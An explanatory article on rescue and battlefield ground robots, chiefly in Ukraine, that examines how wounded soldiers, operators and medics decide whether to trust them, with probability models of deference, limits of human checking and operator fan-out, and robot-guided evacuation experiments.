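# Rescue and battlefield robots: trust, human oversight and deference in military operations

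## What rescue and battlefield robots do, and what trusting one means

A ground robot, or unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), is a wheeled or tracked vehicle with no driver aboard. A person may steer it remotely, or its software may do some of the steering. Armies and rescue services send ground robots where drones, mines, fire or falling rubble would endanger people. They are now in everyday use in Ukraine. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* reports that ground robots carried out 25,143 supply and evacuation missions there in August 2026, although they still account for at most 0.3% of medical evacuations.

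People near a rescue or battlefield robot often have to decide quickly, and with poor information, whether to act on the messages from its loudspeaker or screen. A wounded man may die because he trusted a robot that was heading into a minefield, or bleed to death because he refused one that was working properly.

### The work

In war, these robots mostly haul loads. A soldier of Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade, quoted in Small Wars Journal (2025), ranks supply and evacuation first among their jobs, then engineering, and attack last. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) recounts that by late 2023 aerial drones had made trucks and armoured vehicles so vulnerable near the front that Ukrainian units began trying out land robots instead. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, reports an estimate that moving 500 kilograms of supplies can take up to ten soldiers,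 each carrying 40 to 50 kilograms, while one robot can carry the same load and make several trips in a night.

Casualty evacuation means moving a wounded person from the place of injury towards treatment. Using a stretcher may expose a medic and two other soldiers to danger. A robot reduces that exposure but does not eliminate it. Euromaidan Press describes one rescue in which comrades carried a man with a nearly severed leg, under fire, to a point the robot could reach. The robot took him to the medics after dark.

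Search is the older civilian job, in which a small robot takes cameras into a collapsed mine or building where rescuers cannot safely go. Robin Murphy, a roboticist who worked at the Crandall Canyon mine disaster in Utah, told the trade magazine Uncrewed Systems that rescue services have been very slow to adopt ground robots. Disasters are rare, so a robot may sit in storage for years and nobody will know how to use it when it is needed.

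Triage means sorting casualties by who should be treated first. A triage robot checks signs such as breathing or visible bleeding and suggests a treatment order to medics. These robots are still in trials. Robots can also guide people who can walk. Ukrainian drones escorted three civilians as they walked to an evacuation point, according to Online.UA's *Ukrainian fighters saved an elderly woman in the Donetsk region*. Researchers have built ground robots that lead people out of buildings, and have watched people follow one that had already made a mistake guiding them.

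### Who or what is steering

Under remote control, a person steers the robot over a radio, cable or satellite link. For example, a soldier might use a hand-held controller to drive a robot carrying a wounded man around a crater, watching the view from the robot on a small screen. That soldier is the operator, a word that also covers someone who only supervises. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that jamming, weather or terrain can interrupt a radio link. A fibre-optic cable resists jamming, but it limits the robot's range and shrapnel can cut it.

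Autonomy means that the robot chooses some of its own actions without a person's command for each. A modest form is driving along a planned route. The news site Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator* describes a supply trip of this kind, run in 2026 by the "Lava" regiment of Ukraine's National Guard. One vehicle drove the route beforehand and scanned it with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to build a three-dimensional model of the ground. The supply vehicle then navigated by that model and used its cameras to detect the road, the road's edges and any obstacles. The operator could change the route and set speeds for each stretch. According to the regiment, the vehicle covered 93% of the 20 kilometres this way, and the operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* describes the trip as "without human intervention", which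 the regiment's figures contradict.

In a hypothetical rescue, a robot with full choice of action would find two wounded soldiers, decide which one to fetch first, choose the route, and turn back if the risk looked too high, all without human command. RAND found in April 2026 that most ground robots were still remotely controlled, and that their autonomy tended to be limited to single functions such as highlighting enemy positions. An official at Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology programme, also told UNITED24 Media that the operator remained central.

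A single trip can mix these arrangements, as the Lava run did. The vehicle looks the same from outside whether a soldier or a program is driving.

### One wrong instruction, three people

In a hypothetical evacuation, a soldier with a shattered leg lies in a dugout several kilometres from the nearest surgeon, and a ground robot has until dawn to fetch him. The robot's route software uses a two-day-old scan. Heavy rain has fallen since, so a stream crossing that the software marks as passable is now too deep.

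The mistaken route appears as a green line on the operator's screen. Her camera shows something dark at the crossing, but the picture keeps freezing and the software has been right all week, so she approves the route. She tells the soldier through the robot's loudspeaker to crawl to the crossing and wait there. He has heard the water rising all night, but he has no map, he is losing blood, and the voice sounds sure. At the aid station, a medic reads a status line giving the pick-up point and arrival time. The medic holds a surgical team ready, and the commander stands down the stretcher party that could have gone instead.

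The three have different information to rely on. The operator knows the machine best and can stop it, but sees the ground only through its camera. A Ukrainian operator with the call sign Magician told Agence France-Presse, in a report carried by The Standard, that grey smoke filled his monitor when his robot hit a mine with a wounded soldier aboard. For five minutes he believed the man was dead. Then he saw a figure crawling away, and his team sent another robot. A bad connection makes the operator's view worse. A navigator told CEPA, a policy institute, that he once took two and a half hours to guide a casualty robot over 1.7 kilometres because the satellite connection dropped every five metres.

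The wounded soldier may know the ground far better than anyone watching a screen, but he knows almost nothing about the condition of the vehicle or its link to the operator. He also bears the physical risk. Meheut and Konovalova of the New York Times report that a wounded soldier named Chausov was told by his brigade that a remote-controlled tracked vehicle would come for him. He dragged himself aboard with his wounded legs dangling. Within 20 minutes the vehicle hit a mine. He survived and crawled into a trench, where he was stranded again.

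The medic and the commander make decisions that commit other people, relying only on a report without seeing the ground or the machine. Caution also carries risks. Censor.NET's *Evacuation of wounded using ground-based robotic complex*, which retells a New York Times story, describes a soldier named Oleksandr who waited three days for a robot because the vehicle might have got stuck in ground softened by rain. The surgical team examined him almost 99 hours after his injury. He survived, but we can't tell from this whether an earlier attempt would have been better.

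### Whose instruction it is

When a robot is remotely controlled, its instructions come from a distant human. The person following them may not know that, or may not know who the human is. In April 2026 Ukrainian drone crews spotted a 77-year-old woman walking along a road exposed to Russian fire and sent a ground robot for her. *Ukrainian ground robot evacuates woman, 77, from grey zone* (Batiuk, 2026) reports that the soldiers covered it with a blanket reading "Grandma, get on" so as not to frighten her. *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) says the message was meant to show her that the robot was friendly, and makes clear that people were steering it. But *Elderly woman rescued by autonomous robot near Ukraine frontline* (Euronews, 2026) described the same robot as driving itself. A newsroom with the video was wrong about who was in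 control, so a frightened person on the road would have little chance of getting it right.

Rescuers first reached Oleksandr with an aerial drone, three days before the ground robot came. The drone hovered over him with its light on, and he thought he was about to die. Then he heard a voice in Ukrainian use his call sign and tell him to crawl towards the light. One pilot had recorded the message and another was flying the drone that played it. The call sign was useful evidence that the drone was friendly, since an enemy crew would probably not have known it. However, a human voice can suggest more human oversight than there is. In the invented evacuation, the soldier hears a person and may suppose she has looked at the crossing, when she has only passed on what the software proposed.

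Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, doubt that anyone can trust a robot the way people trust each other. On their account, trust between people creates obligations on both sides and the risk of betrayal, whereas a robot that fails can only disappoint. Someone who treats a robot as a dependable tool, and continues to judge it, is only relying on it. This is a conceptual argument about social robots, and it applies poorly to remotely controlled ones, because a human operator can honour or betray someone's trust. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes a ground robot that fired a rocket at Russian troops and broadcast a demand that they surrender or die. Seventeen came out with their hands up, and an aerial drone led them to their captors. Fear explains much of their obedience, but the men were also staking their lives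 on people they could not see honouring the surrender.

Wacquez and colleagues add that people also trust or distrust the institutions that deploy robots, which they find research on social robots has barely examined. This could matter a great deal at the front, where a soldier who has seen his brigade bring others home may board a vehicle he knows nothing about.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. The agent can be a machine or a person, including the person behind the machine.

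Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. According to Lee and See, beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Often they don't, as when an operator trusts the route software but drives by hand because she has no time to switch it on. People may also rely on a machine they distrust. A wounded man may climb aboard a robot because nothing else is coming. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire and reliance by watching what people do, so a study that records only obedience has not measured trust. Nor can researchers establish from a questionnaire what the same person would do under fire.

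Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its performance in the situation warrants, and undertrust means relying on it less. Lee and See use "overtrust" for an attitude, trust that exceeds what the machine can do, and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They borrow the terms "misuse" and "disuse" for the behaviour of relying on a machine too much or too little. Their examples are civilian. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

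Deciding how much trust a situation warrants is hard. A Ukrainian platoon commander acknowledged, in UNIAN's report, that the wounded do not always agree to travel by robot. Such a refusal can't be classed as undertrust without knowing how the robot would have performed and what the alternative was. The navigator with the failing satellite link guessed that 95 of 100 such missions would fail, so a man who declined that ride would have judged the machine correctly. On a dry, scouted route with a steady link, the same refusal could be a fatal mistake.

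Lee and See call the match between trust and capability calibration, and they add two finer measures. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes, so an operator whose confidence barely drops after the rain has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions. For example, a soldier might count on the robot's motor but doubt its map. Calibration is different from the level of trust. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026), the scenario with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust and the lowest task success. The people in the simulation were software agents, so the result illustrates the distinction but is not evidence of how soldiers behave.

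Deference and automation bias are two ways of going along with a machine. Deference is following a machine's guidance when one's own evidence points the other way, as the soldier does if he crawls to a stream he has heard rising. It can be the right choice, since a drone's thermal camera may well detect what a man on the ground cannot see. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The operator shows it if the green line leads her to stop examining the dark patch on her screen. She may then have no contrary evidence to override because she did not look for any.

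Armies and engineers address these risks by giving a person power over the machine, which they describe in two ways that are easily confused. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot complete an action until a person approves it. Human oversight is a stricter standard, because the person must be able to notice the machine's error and have the time, information and authority to stop it. The invented evacuation had a human in the loop, since the robot could not set off until the operator approved the route. She had the authority to stop it, but with a frozen picture and a scan two days old, she had too little information to know that she should. Operators may come to lack time even more than information. The commander of the Lava regiment's robot battalion says the operator is turning from a driver into a dispatcher, and he wants one dispatcher to manage several vehicles at once.

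## When following a machine makes sense, and why checks on it fail: theory

In the invented evacuation, the soldier hears a stream rising, but the robot's software marks the crossing as passable. How much he should trust the software over his own hearing depends mainly on how often each is right. Elementary probability gives an exact answer for a simplified version of his problem.

### Who is probably right in a disagreement

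Suppose the crossing was equally likely to be passable or impassable before anyone looked. The soldier judges such crossings correctly with probability p, and the machine with probability r. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one does not change the chance of a mistake by the other.

They can disagree in two ways. Either the machine is right and the soldier wrong, with probability r(1 − p), or the soldier is right and the machine wrong, with probability p(1 − r). Once he knows that they disagree, the chance that the machine is right is:

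r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)]

Say the soldier is right 70% of the time and the machine 90%. Over 100 crossings, only the machine will be right on 27 and only the soldier on 7, so the machine is right in 27 of their 34 disagreements, or about 79%. If the machine is right only 60% of the time, it is right in 18 of 46 disagreements, or about 39%. Under these assumptions, the machine is right in more than half of disagreements exactly when its accuracy, r, exceeds the soldier's, p, so he should follow it in that case and otherwise ignore it.

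A high rate of deference therefore does not prove overtrust. Someone who always deferred to the 90% accurate machine would be following the best available policy but would still be wrong in about one in five disagreements. An investigator who saw only those errors might well call it overtrust.

Other people's opinions can change whether a soldier should follow the machine. Shapley and Grofman (1984) proved in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* that, when members judge independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, a group does best by weighting each member's vote by log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the member's chance of being right. In natural logarithms, a soldier who is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and a machine that is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. If two such soldiers both disagree with the machine, it still outweighs them, and it is right in 62% of those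 cases. Three soldiers who agreed with each other would outweigh it. *Are two better than one* applies this result to groups of three and concludes that a simple majority vote beats the best member only if any two members' weights add up to more than the third's. The two soldiers' weights add up to less than the machine's, so the group should follow the machine rather than take a majority vote.

Choosing the more accurate party every time gives 90% accuracy. At least one of the two is right on 97 crossings out of 100, so a person who knows when to overrule the machine could do better. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) argues that a person and an aid together outperform the better of the two only if the person judges well when to accept the advice. Suppose the soldier, who is right 70% of the time overall, is close enough to hear the water on four crossings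 in ten. He is right 95% of the time on those crossings and 53% of the time on the others, where he is nearly guessing. If he trusts himself when he can hear the water and the machine when he can't, he will be right 92% of the time.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses this skill using signal detection theory, which describes how observers tell a faint signal from noise. Its model separates how well people distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice from how readily they accept advice in general. When the AI is more accurate than the person, a tendency to accept its advice helps, and it helps more as the person gets better at telling correct advice from incorrect. The paper compares this with an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement. By its formula, if each person is right 70% of the time and the machine 90%, the arrangement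 is right 87% of the time. This is worse than the machine alone, because a less accurate person settles the disagreements. If the machine is also right 70% of the time, the arrangement reaches 78%, which is better than any of them alone.

### Costs, shared errors and unknown accuracy

The rule so far treats both mistakes as equally bad, but at a flooded crossing a soldier who wrongly goes may drown, while one who wrongly stays may lose only a night. He should go if the odds that the machine is right are higher than the ratio of the first loss to the second. The table gives that limit for a person who is right 70% of the time and thinks the crossing is impassable.

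| Machine's accuracy | Chance that it is right when the person disagrees | Going makes sense if a wrong "go" is less than this many times as bad as a wrong "stay" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 0.6 |
| 70% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 63% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 79% | 3.9 |
| 95% | 89% | 8.1 |

If drowning is ten times as bad as a lost night, he should refuse the 90% machine even though it is probably right. To follow a machine, he would need one that is right about 96% of the time. But if he is bleeding heavily, waiting may be the worse mistake, so he could reasonably follow a machine that is less accurate than he is.

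Prior odds matter as much as the consequences of errors. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes how a machine's alarm raises the prior probability of danger and the absence of an alarm lowers it. Suppose one casualty in 20 has hidden bleeding, and a triage robot that is right 90% of the time flags a man whom a medic, right 70% of the time, thinks is fine. The probability that he is bleeding is 17%, whereas it would be 79% if half of all casualties had hidden bleeding. The medic should still take a second look, since missing a bleed does far more harm than an extra examination, but reordering the whole queue on that flag would be harder to justify.

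When the odds or payoffs change, people seem to adjust their threshold for acting in the right direction but not far enough. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reviews decades of experiments that found this. In two of the studies, participants ran a simulated production line with a red or green warning light. They gave the light more weight when it was more informative, but generally less than they should have. They undertrusted the light, though in a setting with no danger and no commander.

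Shared errors strengthen the case for following the more accurate party in a disagreement, but they make agreement less informative. Suppose the person and the machine both work from the same old scan, and the person also makes eight of the machine's ten errors in 100 crossings. If their errors were independent, they would share only three. With eight shared errors, they disagree on just 24 crossings, and the machine is right on 22 of them, or 92%. When they agree, they are right only 89% of the time, compared with 95% for independent judges, which is no better than the machine's output alone. An operator who approves a route by looking at the map that produced it therefore adds almost no assurance. Similarly, agreement among three robots that carry the same map is little better evidence than the output of one.

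The soldier at the stream is in a better position than the operator because his evidence is newer than the scan. The machine may be 90% accurate in general, but he needs to know how accurate it is at a stream crossing after heavy rain, two days after the scan, and nobody has measured that.

When r is unknown and there is only one decision to make, he can use his best guess at its average instead. If he thinks the machine is equally likely to be working (90% accurate) or broken (50%, no better than a coin flip), he should treat it as 70% accurate. That equals his own accuracy, so when they disagree, he and the machine are equally likely to be right. A disagreement also raises the chance that the machine is broken from 50% to about 60%, because a broken machine contradicts him more often than a working one.

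A good record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A machine with an error rate of 14% would still produce 20 correct routes in a row about one time in 20, and its routes in a dry week are a poor guide to its routes in a wet one. Kalluri cites an experiment in which operators matched their trust to a robot's observed reliability within about 20 interactions, depending on how clear the feedback was. An operator may have that many interactions in a week, but a wounded man usually has only one.

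### What partial checking leaves behind

Oversight is supposed to deal with the cases in which following the machine is a mistake. Its effect depends on how many outputs somebody really examines, and on how good the examination is. If the machine errs at rate e, a person really checks a share v of its outputs, and a check catches an error with probability k, then the remaining error rate is:

e(1 − vk)

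At an error rate of 5%, 50 of 1,000 routes are bad. With k = 0.8, checking every route catches 40 of them and leaves 10, or 1% of all routes. If the operator checks only 30% of the routes, she will look at about 15 of the bad ones and catch 12, which leaves 38, or 3.8% of all routes. An approval button doesn't change this result, because she may press it for all 1,000 routes and still check only 30% of them (v = 0.3). The log would nevertheless record a human in the loop every time.

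Only the product of v and k matters. An order to check everything can therefore fail if it makes the checks hasty. If the operator looks at every route but catches only one error in five, 4% of the routes will still be bad, slightly more than when she checked 30% properly. Shared information lowers k too. If she compares the route with the two-day-old scan, she will not discover that the stream has risen, however long she looks.

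The formula assumes that she checks good and bad routes at the same rate. An operator who can pick out the doubtful ones does much better. If the 30% she checks contain 80% of the errors, the remaining error rate falls from 3.8% to 1.8%. The same skill let the soldier beat the machine's 90%.

The formula also leaves out the correct routes that she rejects. If she wrongly rejects 5% of them, checking all 1,000 routes leaves 10 bad ones in use and turns away about 48 good ones. That makes 58 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if she checks nothing. Checking may still be worthwhile, since rejecting a good route often causes only a delay. But when a casualty is losing blood, the delay may do more harm than a bad route.

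### How many robots one person can supervise

A check takes attention, and the Lava regiment's battalion commander wants one dispatcher to divide hers among several vehicles. Researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah worked out a limit for this two decades ago. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it (neglect time) and how long she needs to get it going again (interaction time). Together these give the share of her attention that one robot demands. The inverse of that share is the "fan-out", the number of robots she can run at once:

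fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose an operator can leave a robot alone for four minutes, after which it needs one minute of her attention. In those four minutes she can attend to four other robots, so the fan-out is five.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) calls this an upper bound and restricts it to identical robots with independent tasks. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) uses a slightly different equation that counts only the robots at work. If a robot stands still while it receives instructions, this equation gives a fan-out of four in this example. The two answers are compatible because the operator has five robots in rotation and one is always standing still.

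Olsen and Wood tested their equation on simulated robots searching a maze. Some students made little effort when paid to take part individually, so Olsen and Wood ran races with cash prizes instead. The simplest robots drove straight ahead until they hit something, and in a cluttered maze each player kept an average of 1.5 of them moving. With robots that could plan a way around nearby obstacles, the average rose to 5.1 in the same maze and 9.1 in a less cluttered one. A smaller display that forced players to scroll reduced the 5.1 to 4.0. The number of robots one person can manage therefore depends on the terrain and the display as well as on the robot.

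Other estimates vary widely. *Plan or not* (2014) calculated a fan-out of 2.3 for a robot that could plan in an urban search-and-rescue task, and 1.7 for one that could not. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military swarms, cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots. It notes that sending one command to many robots raises the limit further. Shared commands suit a swarm searching a field better than several casualty robots on different roads, because the operator has to approve a separate route for each casualty robot.

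One operator can supervise fewer robots in real conditions. An operator who turns back to a robot needs time to work out what it has been doing, and Crandall and colleagues warn that its performance may keep falling during that time. If catching up takes half a minute, the operator can handle three robots instead of five. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, allowed about five seconds for catching up, but an operator whose picture keeps freezing would surely need longer.

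Distrust also lowers the number of robots one operator can run. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by setting robots off at random and timing them until they got stuck. The results were far too high because real users stepped in earlier, either because they had seen a dead end that the robot hadn't detected or because they didn't trust it to get around small obstacles. An operator who returns to each robot after two minutes rather than four can run three robots instead of five. The simulated robots never crashed, and Olsen and Wood expected users to trust real ones less.

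*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten laboratory robots, each learning a handling task, would occupy one shared operator for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, but cautions that such averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once. The five robots in the example leave the operator no spare time. If they need help at random times and for varying lengths of time, a standard queueing calculation (with exponentially distributed times) shows that at least two will need her at once 55% of the time. Each robot then waits an average of 75 seconds for her, and on an exposed road it is a stationary target while it waits.

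Fan-out measures how many robots a person can keep moving, but it doesn't include the time needed to check their routes. Suppose a real check adds one minute to each interaction. With three robots, the operator has just enough time to check every route, and by the earlier formula 1% of the routes she sends out will be bad. With four, she can check only a third of them, and 3.7% will be bad. With five, she can't check any and 5% will be bad, so an army that treats five as the safe number for one operator leaves her no time for oversight.

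### Why people go along with a machine

Nearly 30% of the people in an experiment at Volvo Cars let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times. That figure alone doesn't show whether they expected the car to stop, were slow to notice the object, or noticed it but ran out of time. Researchers and commentators offer several explanations for why people go along with a machine, and these make different predictions.

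If people follow a machine because they believe it is competent, they are roughly applying the rule above with their own estimate of r. They should then defer less when they learn of the machine's errors, even if nothing else about the task changes. They should also be willing to bet on its answer when they have all the time they want and nobody is watching. This is the only explanation that requires them to think the machine is right.

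People may also skip checks to save effort, without having any particular opinion of the machine. Two academics at Wharton business school use the phrase "cognitive surrender" for giving up one's own judgement and adopting an AI's. If effort is the cause, people should check more when checking takes less effort or a mistake would have worse consequences for them, even if the machine's record and their other duties stay the same. Even an operator with nothing else to do would skip checks that are tedious enough.

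In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both failings and proposed that attention explains both. They found that complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of the machine, arises when people have several tasks and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. So even a conscientious operator with a strong reason to be careful should miss errors while she steers a second robot by hand, and catch them again once someone else takes over that robot. A bonus for accuracy would help her much less than it would help an operator who monitors less to save effort. This explanation covers errors that people fail to notice, so it is a poor fit for the soldier, who has noticed the water and has no other task.

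Obedience to authority would explain his behavior better. He may hear a voice from his brigade as an order, and crawl to the stream even though he believes the voice is wrong. If this explanation is right, deference depends on whom the machine appears to represent. People would be more likely to follow the same advice, from a machine with the same record, if it came under a commander's name than under a manufacturer's. Those who complied would still give their own answer if asked in confidence, and many would act on it if they were explicitly allowed to refuse. Permission would not help an operator who hasn't noticed the error.

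Someone with three seconds to decide will tend to end up with whatever happens if she does nothing. She will therefore appear to defer to a robot that drives on unless she stops it, but to distrust one that halts until she approves. Only lack of time, among the explanations for deference, predicts this reversal. The Straits Times notes that AI can shorten the sequence from finding a target to striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds, which puts in doubt how much control a person can exercise in real time.

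An experiment can't tell these causes apart if it counts only how often people abandon their own answer after a machine contradicts them. It would also have to vary the machine's record, how hard it is to check, how much other work people have, the apparent source of the advice or the time allowed, and ask people privately what they believed. Several causes can affect a single evacuation. The operator may approve the route because she is busy with another robot, and the soldier may crawl to the stream because he takes her voice for an order. The commander who stands down the stretcher party may simply believe that the system works.

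## Experiments in which a robot leads people through an emergency

Most experiments on whether people in danger will follow a robot use a building-fire scenario in which the robot shows the way out. Like the soldier at the stream, the evacuee has some evidence of his own, knows little about the robot and has to move soon. He can also walk away from the robot, which many casualties cannot do.

### The mock fire at Georgia Tech

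In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people who had just seen a robot make mistakes would still follow it when an alarm went off. They worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), from the university's research institute, GTRI, describes the procedure.

Volunteers, most of them college students, followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room. For half of the people in the main experiment, the robot went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before finding the right one. The researchers hid the purpose of the study. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that they told volunteers it was partly a test of how well the robot could guide people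 to a room.

Each volunteer then filled in a survey about robots and read an unrelated magazine article with the door closed. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoke, lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. It was pointing away from the nearby doorway the volunteer had come in through, which had exit signs over it.

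All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had watched it go wrong a few minutes earlier. Robinette had thought his team would have to prove that the robot was trustworthy, according to the gadget blog Ubergizmo (2016).

The figure of 26 leaves out four participants. Ubergizmo reports that 30 people took part, that the researchers removed two for unrelated reasons, and that another two stayed in the room, so 26 of 28 followed. Staying put is also dangerous, and GTRI notes that people often fail to leave when a fire alarm sounds. Too few people took part to show that the robot's earlier mistakes made no difference. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had gone astray, 13 people in a row would still follow it about one time in 18.

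It is less clear that these people were wrong to follow the robot. The smoke was in the hallway they had come in by, so they had good reason to want another way out, and they had no evidence that the back exit was blocked. The robot had gotten lost on the way to a conference room, but a volunteer might reasonably think that its main purpose was to guide people to emergency exits. That belief would fit Lee and See's idea of specificity, in which trust attaches to particular functions.

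The Daily Dot reports that students said afterwards that they trusted the robot because of its "emergency guide" sign, and that Robinette wanted to find out whether people would follow a robot without the sign. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure, which fits the obedience explanation.

### When the robot's mistake was in plain sight

The team also ran small follow-up experiments in which the robot failed more obviously. In one, it stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. In another, it pointed to a dark room during the emergency, with furniture blocking the way in.

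In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette reports that 37 of the 42 people in the main and follow-up experiments followed the robot, three left by the marked exit and two waited beside the robot. Subtracting the main experiment leaves 16 people in the follow-ups, 11 of whom followed the robot. According to GTRI, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some headed for the dark room. Most of the people the robot directed there did not leave the way they had come in, although that route was safe.

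The timing of an error therefore seems to matter more than whether the robot made one. Belief in the robot's competence does not easily explain this, because the earlier mistakes should have weakened that belief too. With only 16 people spread over several variations, though, a few different choices would have changed this result.

Politeness is another possible explanation. The volunteers had agreed to follow a robot for an experiment, and going to the exit it pointed to was an obvious way to continue. The Christian Science Monitor lists politeness and the wish to complete the experiment among the researchers' own doubts, along with the students' youth and the lack of real danger. Politeness did not stop three people from leaving by the marked exit, but it could still explain why two others stood next to the robot and waited.

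The experiment also had no human guide for comparison. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), a review by Wagner, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, supports its case for robot guides with an example from the World Trade Center in 2001, when loudspeaker announcements told people to return to their desks. People evidently get bad instructions from other people in emergencies too. If volunteers would also have followed a steward in a high-visibility vest to the same back exit, the experiment would be better evidence of how people behave in emergencies than of how they respond to robots.

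A hidden researcher was controlling the Georgia Tech robot, so the volunteers were unknowingly obeying a person. The experiment shows how people respond to a machine that seems to be guiding them, whether or not it is autonomous.

### Simulations in which people abandoned a faulty robot

The same group had found something quite different in an online simulation. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited people online to find the exit of an office-like maze, seen in first person. Before each of two rounds, players chose whether to have a robot guide. One robot went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, another wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, and a third stopped in a corner well short of it. Each robot behaved the same way in both rounds, but players did not know this in advance.

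In the first version, 106 players could lose a $1 bonus, which began to shrink after 30 seconds. In the second, the researchers asked 129 players to act as they would in a real emergency and gave them 60 seconds to get out and "survive". In each version, 90 players accepted a robot in the first round, 30 for each kind of robot. The table shows what those players did and reported in the second round. It combines the wandering robot with the one that stopped because players reacted to both in nearly the same way.

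| Version | Robot in the first round | Chose the robot again | Said they trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus | Efficient | 25 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Cash bonus | Faulty | 42 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Pretend emergency | Efficient | 29 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Pretend emergency | Faulty | 31 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

In the pretend emergency, about half the players stopped following the robot after one failure, whereas only one in 30 stopped following the efficient robot. The bonus version shows that people can rely on a robot without trusting it. Of the 42 players who went back to a faulty robot, 20 did not say that they trusted it. Some of the 42 thought that its help was better than none or that it would do better next time.

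Of the 31 players who went back to a faulty robot in the simulated emergency, 13 said they did so out of curiosity. Few people would follow a robot out of curiosity in a real fire, so the simulation may overstate how many would follow a robot again after it had failed.

It may also overstate how readily people notice failure. In pilot tests the researchers tried other faults. One robot searched the whole building except where the exit was, and some players followed it for more than 15 minutes before realising that something was wrong. When a robot got stuck against a wall close to the exit, players did not understand what had happened. The researchers dropped these faults because they made the sessions too long or too confusing. The robots that lost half their followers therefore had failures that people could recognise. A casualty robot with an out-of-date map may well fail in a way nobody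 aboard can see.

In the bonus version, 15% of players refused the robot in the first round, and in the pretend emergency 30% did. Many of those who refused said they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine. Refusing gave them better odds of getting out, even though it resembles undertrust. The instructions said that about half of people survived without a robot, and only one robot in three was any good, so a player who took whatever robot came had roughly a 33% chance. The players could not have known that their odds were better, so they were lucky rather than well calibrated.

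### Why the building and the maze gave different results

GTRI attributes the difference to realism, since the simulations had no convincing emergency. Time pressure and fear could well make people less critical of a guide. In the simulations, however, players abandoned a faulty robot more often when their pretend survival was at stake than when they could lose a dollar. This suggests that higher stakes made them more critical, at least over the small range of stakes covered.

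The experiments differed in other ways. Players in the maze chose their guide from a menu before the round began, while volunteers in the building chose with an alarm ringing and smoke in the hallway. A faulty robot in the maze had failed at the same job players could choose it for again, whereas the robot in the building had only taken a detour on the way to a survey. Players who "died" in the first round of the maze were also upset, and almost all vowed to live in the second.

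Politeness could also explain the difference. The online players had nobody in the room to please, and they were free to try the maze alone. They were also older, averaging about 32, and were not mostly students at the university running the study.

The label explains less than it first seems to. The robot in the pretend emergency also carried a sign marking it as an emergency evacuation robot and waved its arms to attract attention, but it still lost about half its followers after one failure that left them worse off. A sign may help persuade people to obey a robot, but here it did not prevent that loss.

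### Repeating an evacuation in virtual reality

Neither result can settle the matter without more variations of the experiment, which are hard to produce with mock fires. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) explains that a staged emergency has to be both convincing and safe. The researchers proposed using virtual reality (VR), in which a headset surrounds the wearer with a simulated scene. They planned to test scenarios with fires and gunmen, and robots that looked more or less human.

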